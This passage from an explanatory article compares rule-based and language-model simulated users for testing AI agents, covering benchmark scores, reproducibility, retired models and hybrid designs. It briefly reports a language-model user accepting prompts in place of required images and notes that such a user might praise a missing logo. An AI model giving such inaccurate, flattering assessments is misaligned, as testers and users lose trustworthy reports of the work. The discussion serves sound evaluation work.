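Researchers have tested much newer models than GPT-4o, but none of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026. Newer models may not be better at simulating users. On the index used by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

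### Choosing between rules and a language model

A developer can read a rule-based simulated user's program to find out why it gave a particular reply. Schatzmann and colleagues could trace their booking system's wasteful behavior to a simulated customer that usually answered when it didn't need to. The instructions given to a language model explain much less of its behavior. The simulated YouTube user accepted prompts instead of images, though nothing in its instructions told it to, and someone had to read the conversations to notice.

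Tests with rule-based users are also easier to repeat than tests with language models, because even when the rules involve chance, the program can reuse the same random numbers. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent's score varied between runs even when the same model played the customer. A company can also withdraw a model. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the creators of tau-bench had used, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. A tester can avoid that problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, though its replies may still vary.

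The advantages of a rule-based user can outweigh its stiff wording for a narrow task such as booking a table. But a rule-based user can't inspect a web page and explain what is wrong with it, so in practice a task such as designing a website needs a language model or a person in the role of the user.

A simulated user can also combine rules with a language model. The rules could store the customer's goal and release the order number only when the agent asks for it, while the language model words each reply. Shi and colleagues' restaurant experiment offers some support for this division, because the system that did best with people had trained on hand-written rules combined with real customers' sentences. This design would directly limit early disclosure, but the language model could still praise a missing logo unless the tester also wrote a rule that checked for the file.
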